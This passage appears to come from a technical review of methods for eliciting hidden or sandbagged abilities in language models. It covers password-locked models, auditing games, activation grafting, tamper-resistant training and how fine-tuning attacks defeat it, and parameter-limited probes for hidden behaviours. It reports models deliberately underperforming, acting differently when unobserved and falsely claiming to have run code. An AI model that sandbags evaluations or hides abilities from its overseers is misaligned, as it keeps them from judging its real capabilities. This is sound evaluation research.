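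| Meta-learning, unrelated tasks | 37% | 61% |
| Weaker model as released | 25% | 27% |
| Weaker model, meta-learning, related tasks | 26% | 34% |

Ordinary few-shot fine-tuning reaches 50%, and meta-learning on related tasks reaches 66%, which is 16 points higher. Multi-task training reaches 58%, so training on related tasks can account for about half of the difference without any meta-learning.

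The first column gives the scores before adaptation. Meta-learning on related tasks had already raised the score from 35% to 44%, so those 9 points can't be due to the 16 examples. This gain could come from greater familiarity with the format or from new knowledge of the subject.

Meta-learning on unrelated tasks barely changed the score before adaptation, from 35% to 37%, but the score after adaptation was 61%, 11 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Since those tasks contained nothing about the subject, the advantage probably reflects a better start. This is the best evidence in the table that the 50% from ordinary fine-tuning was too low. The other 5 points, from 61% to 66%, may come from teaching.

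The weaker model's result supports this reading. Meta-learning on related tasks raised its adapted score from 27% to 34%, so the procedure can apparently teach a little of the skill. A stronger model might gain more than 7 points from the same tasks.

The evaluator could reasonably treat 61% as the best-supported score and report the other two alongside it. None of these controls rules out that some of the 61% came from the 16 examples. With 400 test items, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the gap between 61% and 66% could be chance unless a paired comparison over several support sets confirms it.

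Other results would have changed the conclusion. If meta-learning on unrelated tasks had reached only 51%, nearly all of the gain would have depended on the related tasks, and the evaluator couldn't have told whether those tasks taught the skill or just prepared the model better for adaptation. If the weaker model had reached 60%, the procedure would clearly have been teaching the skill, and the 66% would have been poor evidence about the released model.

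### Testing the method on a locked model

A password-locked model would allow a more direct test because its hidden ability is known. Suppose the model scores 30% without its password and 62% with it, and ordinary few-shot fine-tuning raises the score without the password to 46%. The recovered fraction is then 16/32, or 0.50. If meta-learning on unrelated tasks followed by the same fine-tuning raised the score to 59%, the fraction would be 29/32, or about 0.91. That would be good evidence that meta-learning can recover ability that ordinary fine-tuning misses.

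The evaluator should also test the meta-trained model with the password before adapting it. A score of about 62% would suggest that meta-training taught the model little. A score of 75% would mean that the model had gained ability, so the 0.91 would reflect both recovery and learning.

Meta-training could also unlock the model before it sees the support set. Le and colleagues found that a change derived from grade-school science questions also brought out locked models' knowledge of hazardous subjects. The lock apparently did not depend on the subject, so training on unrelated tasks might remove it. This would still count as elicitation, but it might not work on abilities hidden in other ways. Le and colleagues found that sandbagging induced by prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each required a different change. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be less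 prominent in real models than in password-locked ones.

The test also needs a model that ordinary few-shot fine-tuning can't easily unlock. On eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, Le and colleagues' method recovered 94 to 101% of the hidden ability, about as much as fine-tuning did, so meta-learning could do almost no better. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) describes models that are harder to unlock. They hide an ability through circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen material. On a coding task, only fine-tuning brought out the ability. An evaluator could reduce the number of examples until ordinary fine-tuning failed, then see whether a meta-learned start still worked.

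### Training that makes a model resist adaptation

A developer can also use the two loops for the opposite purpose. The inner loop fine-tunes the model on a harmful task, as an attacker would, and the outer loop changes the starting weights so that this fine-tuning works badly.

The earlier example with a single weight x shows how. Let task A, with loss 0.5x², be the useful task, and task B, with loss 1.5(x − 4)², the harmful one. The developer wants a low loss on A and a high loss on B after one inner step of size 0.25, so the outer loop minimises

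$$0.5x^2-1.5\,\big(0.25(x-4)\big)^2$$

The best start moves from 0, which is ideal for task A, to about −0.92. This raises the loss on A from 0 to 0.43 and the loss on B after one step from 1.5 to 2.27. But a second step lowers the loss on B to 0.14, so the defence works only against an attacker who stops early.

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. They wanted it to identify people's professions from short biographies but not their gender. To measure the blocking, they compared the model with a network that had random weights:

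$$E_n(\theta)=\max_f M\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_f M\big(f(\theta_{\text{random}},D_n)\big)$$

M is the score on the harmful task, and f is a way of adapting the model to n examples D. If E is zero or less, the original training gives the attacker no advantage. Henderson and colleagues tried 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings, and the blocked model still did about as badly as the random network. Training with 16 inner steps was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps. An older method without an inner loop had no apparent effect after fine-tuning.

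*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to larger language models, using the shortcut from first-order MAML. The team tested up to 26 fine-tuning attacks and reported resistance to hundreds of steps. The outer loop in Henderson and colleagues' method had made the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make that loss very high for the first few steps, but the attacker then quickly recovered. When they instead trained the model to be uncertain about the harmful material, it eventually learned to block the simulated attacks at every step.

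Later tests of such defences were less encouraging. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, including one with Tamirisa and colleagues' defence, against eight attacks that fine-tuned the model and one that disturbed its internal signals. For each attack on each model, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered a general knowledge score by no more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 for harmful answers.

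These tests measured whether models still refused harmful requests, so they don't show how well Tamirisa and colleagues' separate method for removing hazardous knowledge held up. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but in tests by other researchers, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps.

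A model with this kind of training can score low after adaptation even if its ability is not low. A fixed budget of 16 examples and 80 steps could fail where a longer run or another fine-tuning method would succeed. Evaluators should ask developers whether they have used such training and, if so, vary the method and settings. They should also check general skills after each run, because Hossain and colleagues found that some attacks produced models that complied with harmful requests but had lost much of their ability.

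It also helps to fine-tune the model on several harmless new tasks. If it learns those normally but stays near chance on the target task, it may be resistant to adaptation, or it may lack the skill, particularly if the developer has successfully removed the knowledge the task requires.

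## How much hidden ability a few examples recover

To find out how much ability few-shot fine-tuning misses, researchers need models whose true ability they know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by hiding an ability behind a password. A few good examples were often enough to recover the ability without the password, but in several experiments the adapted score stayed well below the reference score. Later studies have found more cases of this.

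### Locking a model

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned each model to give a strong model's answer when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answer when it didn't. The usual password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", appeared at both ends of the prompt. Of the prompts without it, 80% contained some other sentence, such as a remark about swordfish, so the model had to distinguish the password from other odd sentences.

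They used four tasks. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects.

| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Problems | Good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,837 | GPT-4's solutions |
| Competition mathematics | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | 12,500 | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining the bug in a program | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,726 | GPT-4's explanations |
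| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | 15,439 | Correct answers |

The reference score is the locked model's score with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues also gave the weak models some training on the strong models' answers, because otherwise the weak models often made no real attempt at the problems. As a result, a locked model without its password tries the task but does badly.

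### One example or several hundred

On the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Training on 512 demonstrations was not much better than training on four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples.

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. The correct letter out of four options carries at most two bits, while the model can learn from every word of a 200-word solution. A model can also memorise 16 such letters very quickly, after which the loss is close to zero and further training changes little.

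In-context learning was a poor alternative for these questions. The MMLU prompts already contained a worked example with the correct answer, but the locked models had learned to answer badly anyway.

Examples from one subject often recovered ability in others. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, and the models recovered just as well in the other areas. This usually worked on MMLU too, though some subjects were better to train on than others. Recovery also spread between subjects with different passwords, and between programming and mathematics in a model locked on both.

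They also tried leaving one subject out when they locked a model, then fine-tuning on that subject. If the model still gave its best answers there, a few examples might have spread that behaviour to the locked subjects. They report in the main text that this was not very effective. In the appendix, they add that the lock had spread to the omitted subject, and that unlocking took about as many examples as in an ordinary locked model. An evaluator therefore gains little by looking for a subject that nobody deliberately locked.

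### When the demonstrator is weak

Evaluators often test models on problems they can't solve well themselves, so their demonstrations may contain many mistakes. To simulate this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model. The adapted models did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their reference scores, no matter how many demonstrations they trained on.

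The likely reason is that the demonstrations teach the model both to try properly and to copy the demonstrator's errors. If the model learned to try before it learned to copy errors, an evaluator could stop training in between, when the score peaks. Greenblatt and colleagues looked for such a peak and found only a small one, in mathematics, so stopping early does little to solve the problem.

Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions such a test can support, since Claude 3's score after fine-tuning might have reflected the earlier model's limits.

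The more recent *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports encouraging results on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Weak supervision reliably brought out the ability of models trained to underperform when the researchers combined fine-tuning on demonstrations with reinforcement learning. This depends on the model being unable to tell training from deployment, according to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*.

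### Good demonstrations that the model can't imitate

In the bug-explanation task, the adapted score never reached the reference score, even with good demonstrations. The strong model had learned this task through reinforcement learning, which produced better explanations than imitating GPT-4 did. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead trained the locked model on the strong model's explanations, its score came very close to the reference score.

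Fine-tuning could therefore have recovered the ability, but only with demonstrations in a style that suited the model. With a real model, evaluators don't have a set of its own best answers to train on. The marking may also have lowered the scores. The researchers accepted an explanation if a program judged it close enough in meaning to the original, so a correct explanation that pointed out a different fault could have failed.

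### Training with rewards from a poor start

An evaluator who has no good demonstrations can still reward correct answers. In Greenblatt and colleagues' version of expert iteration, the locked model answered 640 problems in each round and then trained on the best 64 answers, with ties broken at random. The 50 rounds required marking 32,000 answers.

Each round can increase the share of correct answers up to tenfold. If the model gets 2% of problems right, about 13 of the 640 answers are correct, and they make up a fifth of the 64 it trains on. The other 51 are wrong answers selected by chance.

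Expert iteration and repeated rounds of DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, recovered most of the lost performance on programs and bug explanations. Both methods did worse on mathematics because Pythia-1B is so bad at it that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model to produce random text, they could not recover the ability this way.

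Two changes helped the locked model improve faster. One was to fine-tune it first on a few answers from a somewhat better model, Pythia-7B. This worked best when it ended before the model's validation score had peaked. The other was to replace the right-or-wrong reward with a graded one. For programs, GPT-3.5 gave the grades. The locked model then improved faster at first but later got worse, because the programs GPT-3.5 rated highest did not always work.

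### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compares several ways to recover a hidden ability, including activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal signals. According to Le and colleagues' summary, prompting and fine-tuning both recovered hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions while steering failed, and only fine-tuning worked on code generation.

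The difference may arise because a multiple-choice answer is one letter, so a prompt only has to affect the model's behaviour for that letter. A program may have hundreds of tokens, and the model has to keep writing its best code throughout. If this explanation is right, an evaluator who relies on prompting will tend to underestimate models most on long tasks, which are also where Greenblatt and colleagues needed the fewest demonstrations.

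### One demonstration in the auditing study

The UK AI Security Institute ran a more realistic test with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. In the main part of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared five models, and a second team tried to work out which were underperforming and on which tests.

Two models qualified as underperforming because they scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained their password. Both were versions of Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than any in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments. One, called Cedar, underperformed on many tests, while the other, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises.

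For each test, the second team chose one problem that the model struggled with and that Claude, a stronger model, had solved. They fine-tuned the model on Claude's solution for many passes and kept the saved copy with the best test score. On the tests where Cedar was underperforming, this always raised its score above what it got with the password. Gains tended to be bigger on the tests where it had hidden more ability.

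The team ran out of time to try the method on the hacking exercises, so it missed Oak. When the researchers tried the method afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. The password had raised that score by only 13 points, so the recovered fraction was 35/13, or about 2.7. A fraction that high means either that the example taught Oak something or that the password score was not Oak's true limit. Keeping the copy with the best test score also inflates the gains.

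Training on a different task gave mixed results. Training Cedar on a single science question raised its score by 17 points on the hacking exercises and by 41 points, to 100%, at tic-tac-toe. Oak showed almost no transfer. Training it on an example from a set of reasoning problems raised its score on those problems by 7 points but didn't help with the hacking exercises at all. Oak hid only one ability, so training it on tasks where it hid nothing apparently did not recover that ability.

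This differs from Greenblatt and colleagues' results, where recovery spread widely between subjects. Their models were usually locked on all the subjects tested, so they are more like Cedar. For a model that underperforms on one dangerous skill and behaves normally elsewhere, Oak is probably the better guide.

Some normal models also improved. One gained 10 points on the science questions, and the second team wrongly concluded that it had been underperforming. Llama-3.1-8B, which the team knew to be normal, gained 10 points on the reasoning problems, and it gained just as much on them after training on a programming example. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

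A large gain is therefore not proof of sandbagging. Even with fine-tuning, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly. The study recommends that developers train models on the tested task before dangerous-capability tests. This removes both deliberate underperformance and ordinary failures, so the developer doesn't have to know which was present. The evidence is limited, though, because the study involved only ten models and a single team of investigators.

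### Recovering ability without changing the weights

Fine-tuning needs correct answers and changes the model. Several methods avoid one or both of these by altering the model's internal computation directly.

The simplest method is to add random noise to the weights. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that noise usually makes a normal model worse but often makes a sandbagging model better before it starts to do damage. On Le and colleagues' password-locked models, however, noise recovered only 0 to 3% of the hidden ability. The auditing study tried a version of noise injection on Cedar and Oak. The best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the ordinary score on tests where the models were underperforming and 1.04 times on tests where they were not. That difference is too small to rely on.

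Le and colleagues' method, reference-grafting, is more precise. They run a locked model on the same questions with and without its password and record its internal signals. The average difference between the two sets of signals gives a direction v, scaled to length 1. When the model later runs without the password, they change its signals h to

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v+t\,v$$

Here h · v is the signal's position along the direction. The formula replaces that position with t, the average position when the password is present, and leaves the rest of the signal unchanged. They do this in five layers, chosen by testing which ones bring the model's answers closest to those it gives with the password.

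In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the position was −28 without the password and 68 with it. The threshold for releasing the lock was roughly 31, about 61% of the way between the two. Setting the position to zero covers only 29% of the distance, so it usually isn't enough for this model. Ordinary steering can also fall short because it adds a fixed amount without checking the resulting position. Le and colleagues think this explains why steering failed in *The Elicitation Game*.

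These are the average percentages of the hidden ability that each method recovered on four of their eleven models:

| Locked model | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Position set to zero | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 102% | 34% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 92% | 68% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98% | 90% | 25% | 0% |

Grafting also recovered 94% and 99% of the hidden ability in two of the original locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% in a third. On code generation, it recovered 92% to 105% in three models built for programming, but only 39% in a general-purpose model. It also made that model noticeably worse at programming when the password was present.

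The comparison with fine-tuning is less even than the table suggests, because grafting relied on the password, which fine-tuning doesn't need and an outside evaluator can't use. Grafting needs no correct answers, and two to five pairs of examples are enough to find the direction. But it needs signals from the model when it is giving its best answers, and Le and colleagues used the password to get them. When they built the reference without the password, grafting recovered only about 28%.

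### Switching off attention heads

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, study attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between different places in the text. They record every head's output on 400 questions, once with a prompt that asks for honest answers and once with a prompt that gives the model a reason to answer wrongly. For each prompt, they link the pairs of heads whose outputs vary together most strongly. They also sort the heads into groups based only on the model's behaviour under honest prompts, and use the same groups for both conditions.

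In all four models tested, and with all four ways of forming the groups, heads had fewer links within their own groups when the model was underperforming. Switching off the heads that had lost the most links raised Mistral-24B's MMLU score from 24% to 53%, while switching off random heads gave 22%. Scores under the honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 points.

They also trained a small number of new parameters on the selected heads using four correct demonstrations, which raised Mistral-24B to 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for ordinary fine-tuning on four demonstrations. The bigger difference was in reliability. With Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning on four demonstrations averaged 63.6% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points, while the new method averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3. With sixteen demonstrations, fine-tuning became steady and slightly better, at 73.8%.

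In these experiments, the models underperformed only because they were prompted to, which makes recovery easier to misread. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* reports that several training techniques restored such models' performance by making them worse at following their system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's text), which included the instruction to underperform.

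Niyigaba and colleagues therefore also tested four models from *The Elicitation Game* whose underperformance is built into their weights. Two are password-locked, and the other two have circuit-breaking added to the lock. In the second row, the evaluator starts the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer. The margins are standard deviations over five runs.

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
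|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Reply started for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Noise | 15.6 ± 2.8% | 15.5 ± 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.1 ± 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 39.2 ± 11.9% | 21.5 ± 11.0% | 55.2 ± 5.2% | 34.0 ± 10.6% |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 28.2 ± 17.1% | 17.8 ± 4.2% | 58.4 ± 2.3% | 29.4 ± 10.7% |
| Selected heads switched off | 57.6% | 51.4% | 61.1% | 36.8% |
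| Selected heads trained | 52.3 ± 1.0% | 51.6 ± 1.7% | 57.1 ± 3.2% | 39.2 ± 5.8% |

On the two locked models, five examples in the prompt did far better than fine-tuning. This seems to contradict Le and colleagues, whose fine-tuning recovered at least 90% of the ability in every locked model. The number of examples may explain the difference, because Niyigaba and colleagues used only a handful, and Greenblatt and colleagues had found that multiple-choice questions need a few hundred. The subject of the examples could also matter, because Niyigaba and colleagues drew theirs from general MMLU questions, while *The Elicitation Game* locked its models on questions about hazardous subjects.

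Circuit-breaking gave less consistent results. In Niyigaba and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning worked better on circuit-broken models than on models with only a password lock, although circuit-breaking is supposed to make recovery harder. Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken model and found that fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of its ability, while grafting recovered nothing. The model still had the ability, since it did well when given its password.

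Le and colleagues also show that a multiple-choice score can overstate recovery. On a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the hidden ability when they looked only at the probabilities of the answer letters. But when the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery was 35% counting only coherent answers.

### Are artificial locks too easy to undo?

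In all these tests, researchers added the locks on purpose, usually with a short fine-tuning run at the end of training. A common objection is that fine-tuning may change only a model's surface behaviour, so a little more fine-tuning could easily reverse it. If real models hide abilities more deeply, the same few examples might recover much less.

Some evidence supports this. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a locked model for many passes on a few of the weak model's bad answers slightly raised its score on two of the four tasks. Those answers couldn't have taught the model to do better, so the training must have disturbed the lock. They argue that this explains only a small part of their main results, because the effect was much smaller than the gain from good demonstrations and was strongest with four times as many passes. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning*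 reports similar difficulty in creating underperforming models that could withstand even weak training techniques.

Greenblatt and colleagues' main reply is an experiment on very small models with 18 million weights. The task was to apply a sequence of simple functions to four digits. When locked, the models treated half of the 32 functions as if they did nothing. Some models learned the task before the lock, while others learned both together. Those that learned both together needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but they all unlocked, and the number of examples was still small.

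How much a fourfold increase in examples matters depends on the task. Needing four worked solutions instead of one is no obstacle, but if multiple-choice questions normally take 300 examples, they would now take 1,200, which is more than most evaluators would call few-shot. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that locks trained with more data were harder to undo. A developer's full-scale training could have the same effect, though a toy task with digits can't show how large it would be.

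Another experiment replaced the password with a difference in setting. One model learned to solve mathematics problems well in English but badly in Spanish with a different notation for formulas. A few examples were enough to bring out correct solutions in Spanish, although the model had seen none during that training. This is closer to how an ordinary model might fail, for instance by doing badly in an unfamiliar format.

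Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for wrong answers when the prompt suggested an evaluation and for correct answers otherwise. They varied the prompt's wording so that the model couldn't rely on one phrase. Grafting still recovered 95 to 101% of the hidden ability in three families of models. But it failed in three out of four runs when the model wrote its answers freely during this training.

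None of these replies deals with a model that hides an ability for reasons of its own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that such a model might perform well whenever it recognises that it is in training and underperform elsewhere. Under reinforcement learning, it could avoid correct answers so consistently that there would be nothing to reward. The Decoder adds that the weak-supervision study used only short, single-step tasks, and that a model working on a long programming or research project would have more chances to make subtle, deliberate mistakes.

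Ordinary failures may also be harder to correct because the model has had less practice using the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models had recently practised giving strong answers, so good behaviour was probably easy to recover. A real model may have learned a skill from a few scattered pages early in training and never have used it to answer a question. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that their results are less informative about accidental failures like this than about deliberate sandbagging. The successes with one demonstration therefore seem to show what fine-tuning can do in favourable conditions, while the failures are likely to carry over to real models.

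### When the adapted score is too low

The most common cause of a low adapted score in these studies is poor demonstrations. An evaluator can check for this by grading the demonstrations. If they are 40% correct and the adapted model scores 45%, the quality of the demonstrations may be limiting the model's score, and adding more from the same source probably won't help. The evaluator could collect fewer, better demonstrations or train the model with reinforcement learning after fine-tuning it on the demonstrations.

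Even with excellent demonstrations, the score can understate the model's ability if the model has trouble imitating them. In that case, the loss on the support set stays high after many passes. The evaluator can then switch to expert iteration, which trains the model on its own best answers.

The number of examples matters most when answers are short. Sixteen multiple-choice questions are probably too few to recover the ability of a model trained to answer such questions incorrectly. If the score is still climbing at the largest support set the evaluator can use, the model's true ability is probably higher than that score. Very small sets also make single runs unreliable, so an evaluator could easily mistake one bad run for a missing ability. On a set of school science questions, Qwen3-32B's score had a standard deviation of 32 points between runs after fine-tuning on four demonstrations,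 compared with 1 point after fine-tuning on sixteen.

The examples should also come from the tested task whenever possible. Oak's result shows that a model can respond normally to training on everything else while the tested ability stays hidden. An evaluator who has no demonstrations and has to rely on rewards should first check how often the model already succeeds, since a stalled run is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

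The in-context learning score can also show that the training has gone wrong. On the two password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, putting five examples in the prompt gave scores 19 to 34 points higher than fine-tuning did. An evaluator who used only fine-tuning would have missed an ability that anyone could bring out with a prompt. When the score after training is lower than the prompted score, the prompted score is the better estimate of what the model can do.

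## Whether the examples revealed an ability or taught it

An adapted score can also be too high if the examples taught the model something it lacked and the evaluator credits the released model with the result. Real models have no password score to compare against, so evaluators need other ways to tell how much of a gain came from teaching.

### What a few examples can teach

The simplest thing the examples can teach is a fact. Suppose one of 16 training questions about plant diseases mentions which fungus causes a certain blight, and several test questions depend on knowing it. The adapted model can answer them using what it learned from that example, even though no question appears in both sets. Searching the test questions for names that appear in the examples will find most cases like this.

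Examples can also teach a method, such as the rule of a letter-shifting cipher. Written solutions do this much better than bare answers. The answer letters for 16 four-option questions carry at most 32 bits of information. Sixteen written solutions of 300 tokens each would carry about 3,400 bits if each token gave the model 0.7 bits of new information on average. Greenblatt and colleagues needed the fewest demonstrations to recover hidden abilities on tasks with long answers, but long answers can also teach the most.

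A model may instead learn a shortcut. People who write multiple-choice questions sometimes make the correct option the longest, and a model can pick this up from 16 examples. Its score then rises across the whole test although it knows no more about plants. Keeping the examples separate from the test questions doesn't help, because the same person wrote both. The evaluator can check for a shortcut by showing the model only the options. If the original model scores 25% on the options alone and the adapted model scores 40%, training has taught it to use clues in the options.

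An evaluator has the most reason to suspect that a large gain came from teaching the model a skill, rather than revealing one it had, when the whole skill could be explained in a few sentences or when a stronger model wrote long demonstrations of it. Teaching is also more likely when the support set is larger or more similar to the test.

### Limiting what training can change

One way to rule out teaching is to train too few parameters to hold the skill. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model's score and its score after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The pattern held across subjects, task formats, model families and sizes, and also in reasoning models.

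A logistic curve, which is shaped like an S, fits the relation between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. As an illustration, take a logistic curve in the logarithm of the number of parameters P that passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000:

$$r(P)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.47\,(\log_{10}P-2)}}$$

It gives 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000, so each tenfold increase adds a lot in the middle of the curve and little near the top.

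Training 100 parameters can't teach a model a large body of knowledge, such as two thousand French translations, because at 16 bits each the parameters hold only 1,600 bits, about as much as two sentences of plain text. If training them greatly improves the model's French vocabulary, most of that vocabulary must already have been in the other weights. But the training could still teach a short rule, such as shifting every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. There are only 25 such shifts, so five bits are enough to specify one.

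The half of the gap that 100 parameters don't recover could be existing ability that takes more parameters to bring out, or it could be something the model learned from full fine-tuning, which sets the 100% mark. The 95% figure is weaker evidence of existing ability than the 50% figure, because 10,000 parameters hold 160,000 bits, enough to store several thousand word pairs.

The measured gain also depends on the training method. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 76% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Reinforcement learning on 13 parameters raised its score to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same number raised it only to 83%. Supervised fine-tuning on 120 parameters added one more point. An evaluator who used only supervised fine-tuning would have concluded that training 13 parameters could bring out a gain of 7 points, when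 the true figure was at least 15.

Limiting how many parameters can change is especially useful for reinforcement learning. A long run can include millions of graded answers, so even training on a single problem gives the model many chances to learn. But if only 13 parameters can change, everything the model learns has to fit into about 208 bits.

### Comparing a model with controls

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, apply a looser limit to behaviours rather than skills. They look for behaviours that a model shows only in situations an auditor might not think to test. They made five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with one bad habit, such as failing to mention an obvious danger. The habit appeared only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answer. Each version had a control that never learned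 the habit.

Ten standard attacks, such as writing the start of the model's reply for it, didn't distinguish the models with a hidden habit from their controls. Kane and colleagues then trained each model on 450 examples of the habit, updating a random 5% of the parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden habit then showed it more than its control did. With too few trainable parameters, neither model learned anything, and with too many, both learned the habit and the difference disappeared.

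The method also worked on seven models from AuditBench, a collection of models that other researchers had trained to hide behaviours. This time the 200 training examples were related to the hidden behaviour but were not examples of it. For example, for a model that was sceptical of laws on AI, they were arguments for deploying powerful models quickly. Training 10 to 20% of an adapter most clearly separated these models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B.

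Kane and colleagues also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any, but only a large automated search had found prompts that trigger this. After training on 5% of the adapter, the model showed the behaviour 64% as strongly as after training on all of it. For two behaviours that the same search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%.

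Five percent of an adapter is still a very large number of parameters, so the storage argument doesn't apply to these results, and the evidence comes entirely from the controls. A fixed threshold would not work, because the required share varied even for a single behaviour. Google's Gemma-3 27B, which tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, needed 15 to 25% of the adapter to show this fully in one comparison and only about 5% in another. Kane and colleagues give no error rates and did not compare their method with others under realistic conditions.

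An evaluator could test skills the same way, by checking whether a model learns the target skill with fewer trained parameters than it needs for other skills of similar difficulty. The main problem would be finding comparable skills. Gemma needed more of the adapter to learn to answer English questions in Greek than to express distress, but answering in another language may be a bigger change.

### Counting the information absorbed

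Another approach is to measure how much the model learned from its examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) does this by using the model to compress the answers. If a model gives the right answer probability p, encoding that answer takes −log₂ p bits. That is 2 bits at a probability of 0.25, 1 bit at 0.5 and 0.32 bits at 0.8.

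In a thought experiment, Alice and Bob have identical copies of the untrained model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first answer, using the model's probabilities to keep the message as short as possible, and both then train their copies on it in exactly the same way. The next answer usually takes fewer bits because the model has improved. Once Alice has sent every answer, Bob can reproduce her trained model without receiving its weights.

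Some of the bits Alice sent describe details that even the trained model couldn't have predicted on new questions. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts them:

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The first term sums the model's loss on each answer y, measured just before the model trains on that answer, and n is the number of examples. In the second term, θ* is the final weights and L is the final model's average loss per answer on held-out items, in bits. Training may continue for many passes, but the first term includes only losses from the first pass.

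Suppose two models learn from five labelled examples. For each example, the table shows the probability each model gives to the right label before training on that example, and the corresponding loss in bits.

| Example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 (2.00 bits) | 0.25 (2.00 bits) |
| 2 | 0.8 (0.32 bits) | 0.25 (2.00 bits) |
| 3 | 0.8 (0.32 bits) | 0.25 (2.00 bits) |
| 4 | 0.8 (0.32 bits) | 0.5 (1.00 bit) |
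| 5 | 0.8 (0.32 bits) | 0.8 (0.32 bits) |
| Total cost | 3.29 bits | 7.32 bits |

Suppose both models end up giving the right label a probability of 0.8 on held-out items. Encoding five new labels would then take 5 × 0.322 = 1.61 bits. The excess is 3.29 − 1.61 = 1.68 bits for model A and 7.32 − 1.61 = 5.71 bits for model B.

For both models, the loss on a held-out label fell from 2 bits to 0.32. Model A's excess equals this reduction for one label, so one example was enough to produce the whole improvement. Model B's excess equals the reduction for about 3.4 labels. A low excess relative to the improvement suggests that the model already had most of what it needed.

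The final probability must be measured on held-out items. Suppose the five labels are random and each takes 2 bits to encode, for a total of 10. After many passes, the model has memorised them and gives each one a probability of 0.99. The excess calculated from that probability would be 9.9 bits, although the model has learned nothing of general use. On held-out items its probability is still 0.25, so the excess is zero.

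The excess can be negative. If memorising makes the model so overconfident that it gives the right label a probability of only 0.1 on new items, the excess is 10 − 16.6 = −6.6 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected excess is never negative if no training step makes the model worse, on average, on new items.

### How the excess grows with more examples

A single total can be hard to interpret, so Donoway and colleagues also look at how the excess per example changes as the training set grows. They use simplified mathematical models to show what to expect.

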